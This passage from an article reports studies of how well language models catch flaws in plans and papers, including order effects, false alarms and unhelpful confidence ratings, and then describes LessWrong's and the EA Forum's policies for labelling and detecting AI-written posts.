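Ebadian and colleagues read the explanations that models gave for choosing the flawed plan. The models had often identified the problem but accepted the plan's justification for it, or treated extra detail as a sign of rigour. Some criticised a choice when they saw the plans in one order and praised the same choice when the order was reversed. Accepting a text's own justifications is a bigger problem in checking essays than bare calculations, because essays are full of them. A reader also usually has only one version of an essay, so a model can't compare it with another. When models had to score each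 plan separately, Opus 5 rated the sound one higher only 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Telling the models that one plan contained a flaw made them better at finding it. A reader can likewise ask a model to find the error in an essay instead of asking whether the essay is sound, but the model may then produce an objection even if the essay has no error. Bianchi's checker averaged almost one false alarm per paper. Some came from unusual notation, and one arose because the text-conversion software had dropped a square root sign.

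A model's stated confidence does not always help readers spot its errors. In Ebadian's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence in every answer. Google offered its tool to authors before two computer science conferences. Over 90% of survey respondents found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Some complained that it reported errors in correct proofs. An author can dismiss such a claim in private, but if it is posted on a forum, someone has to refute it in front of readers who may not be able to judge who is right.

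None of these tests measures how well models judge a loose analogy. Bianchi's team excluded anything without a clear right answer. A model can check Pope's multiplication or look up whether young animals learn from their parents, but there is no established answer to whether training an AI is more like natural selection or like learning in a single brain. A model can list differences between any two things, but the critic still has to show that one of those differences breaks the argument. Even when flaws were planted in experimental plans, human validators sometimes agreed that a plan had changed but not that it had become worse.

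### Rules for machine-written criticism

In early 2026 LessWrong began requiring authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block. Code is exempt, and so are facts and arguments found with a model's help but written up in the author's own words. A critic may therefore use a model to find an error and post the script that demonstrates it, but has to write the objection personally or label it. An automated detector rejects posts that appear to break the rule, even those by established users.

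The moderators made the rule because they think a post should be testimony. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim shouldn't have to answer that they didn't write the sentence and don't really believe it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who dictates posts and has a model tidy them up, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his widely read essays. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by every word. Habryka replied that he didn't trust people, including many with high karma, to judge this correctly, though he and another moderator thought Nanda's posts were fine.

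In July 2026, the EA Forum stopped relying on authors to disclose their use of AI, because some disclosed it unnecessarily while others posted low-effort machine text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The forum now scans every post with Pangram, a commercial detector, and labels it with the amount of AI writing it contains. Neither forum's detector tests whether a claim is true. The EA Forum also doesn't label comments, where much of the criticism appears. It only asks commenters to disclose when they have used AI to write one.
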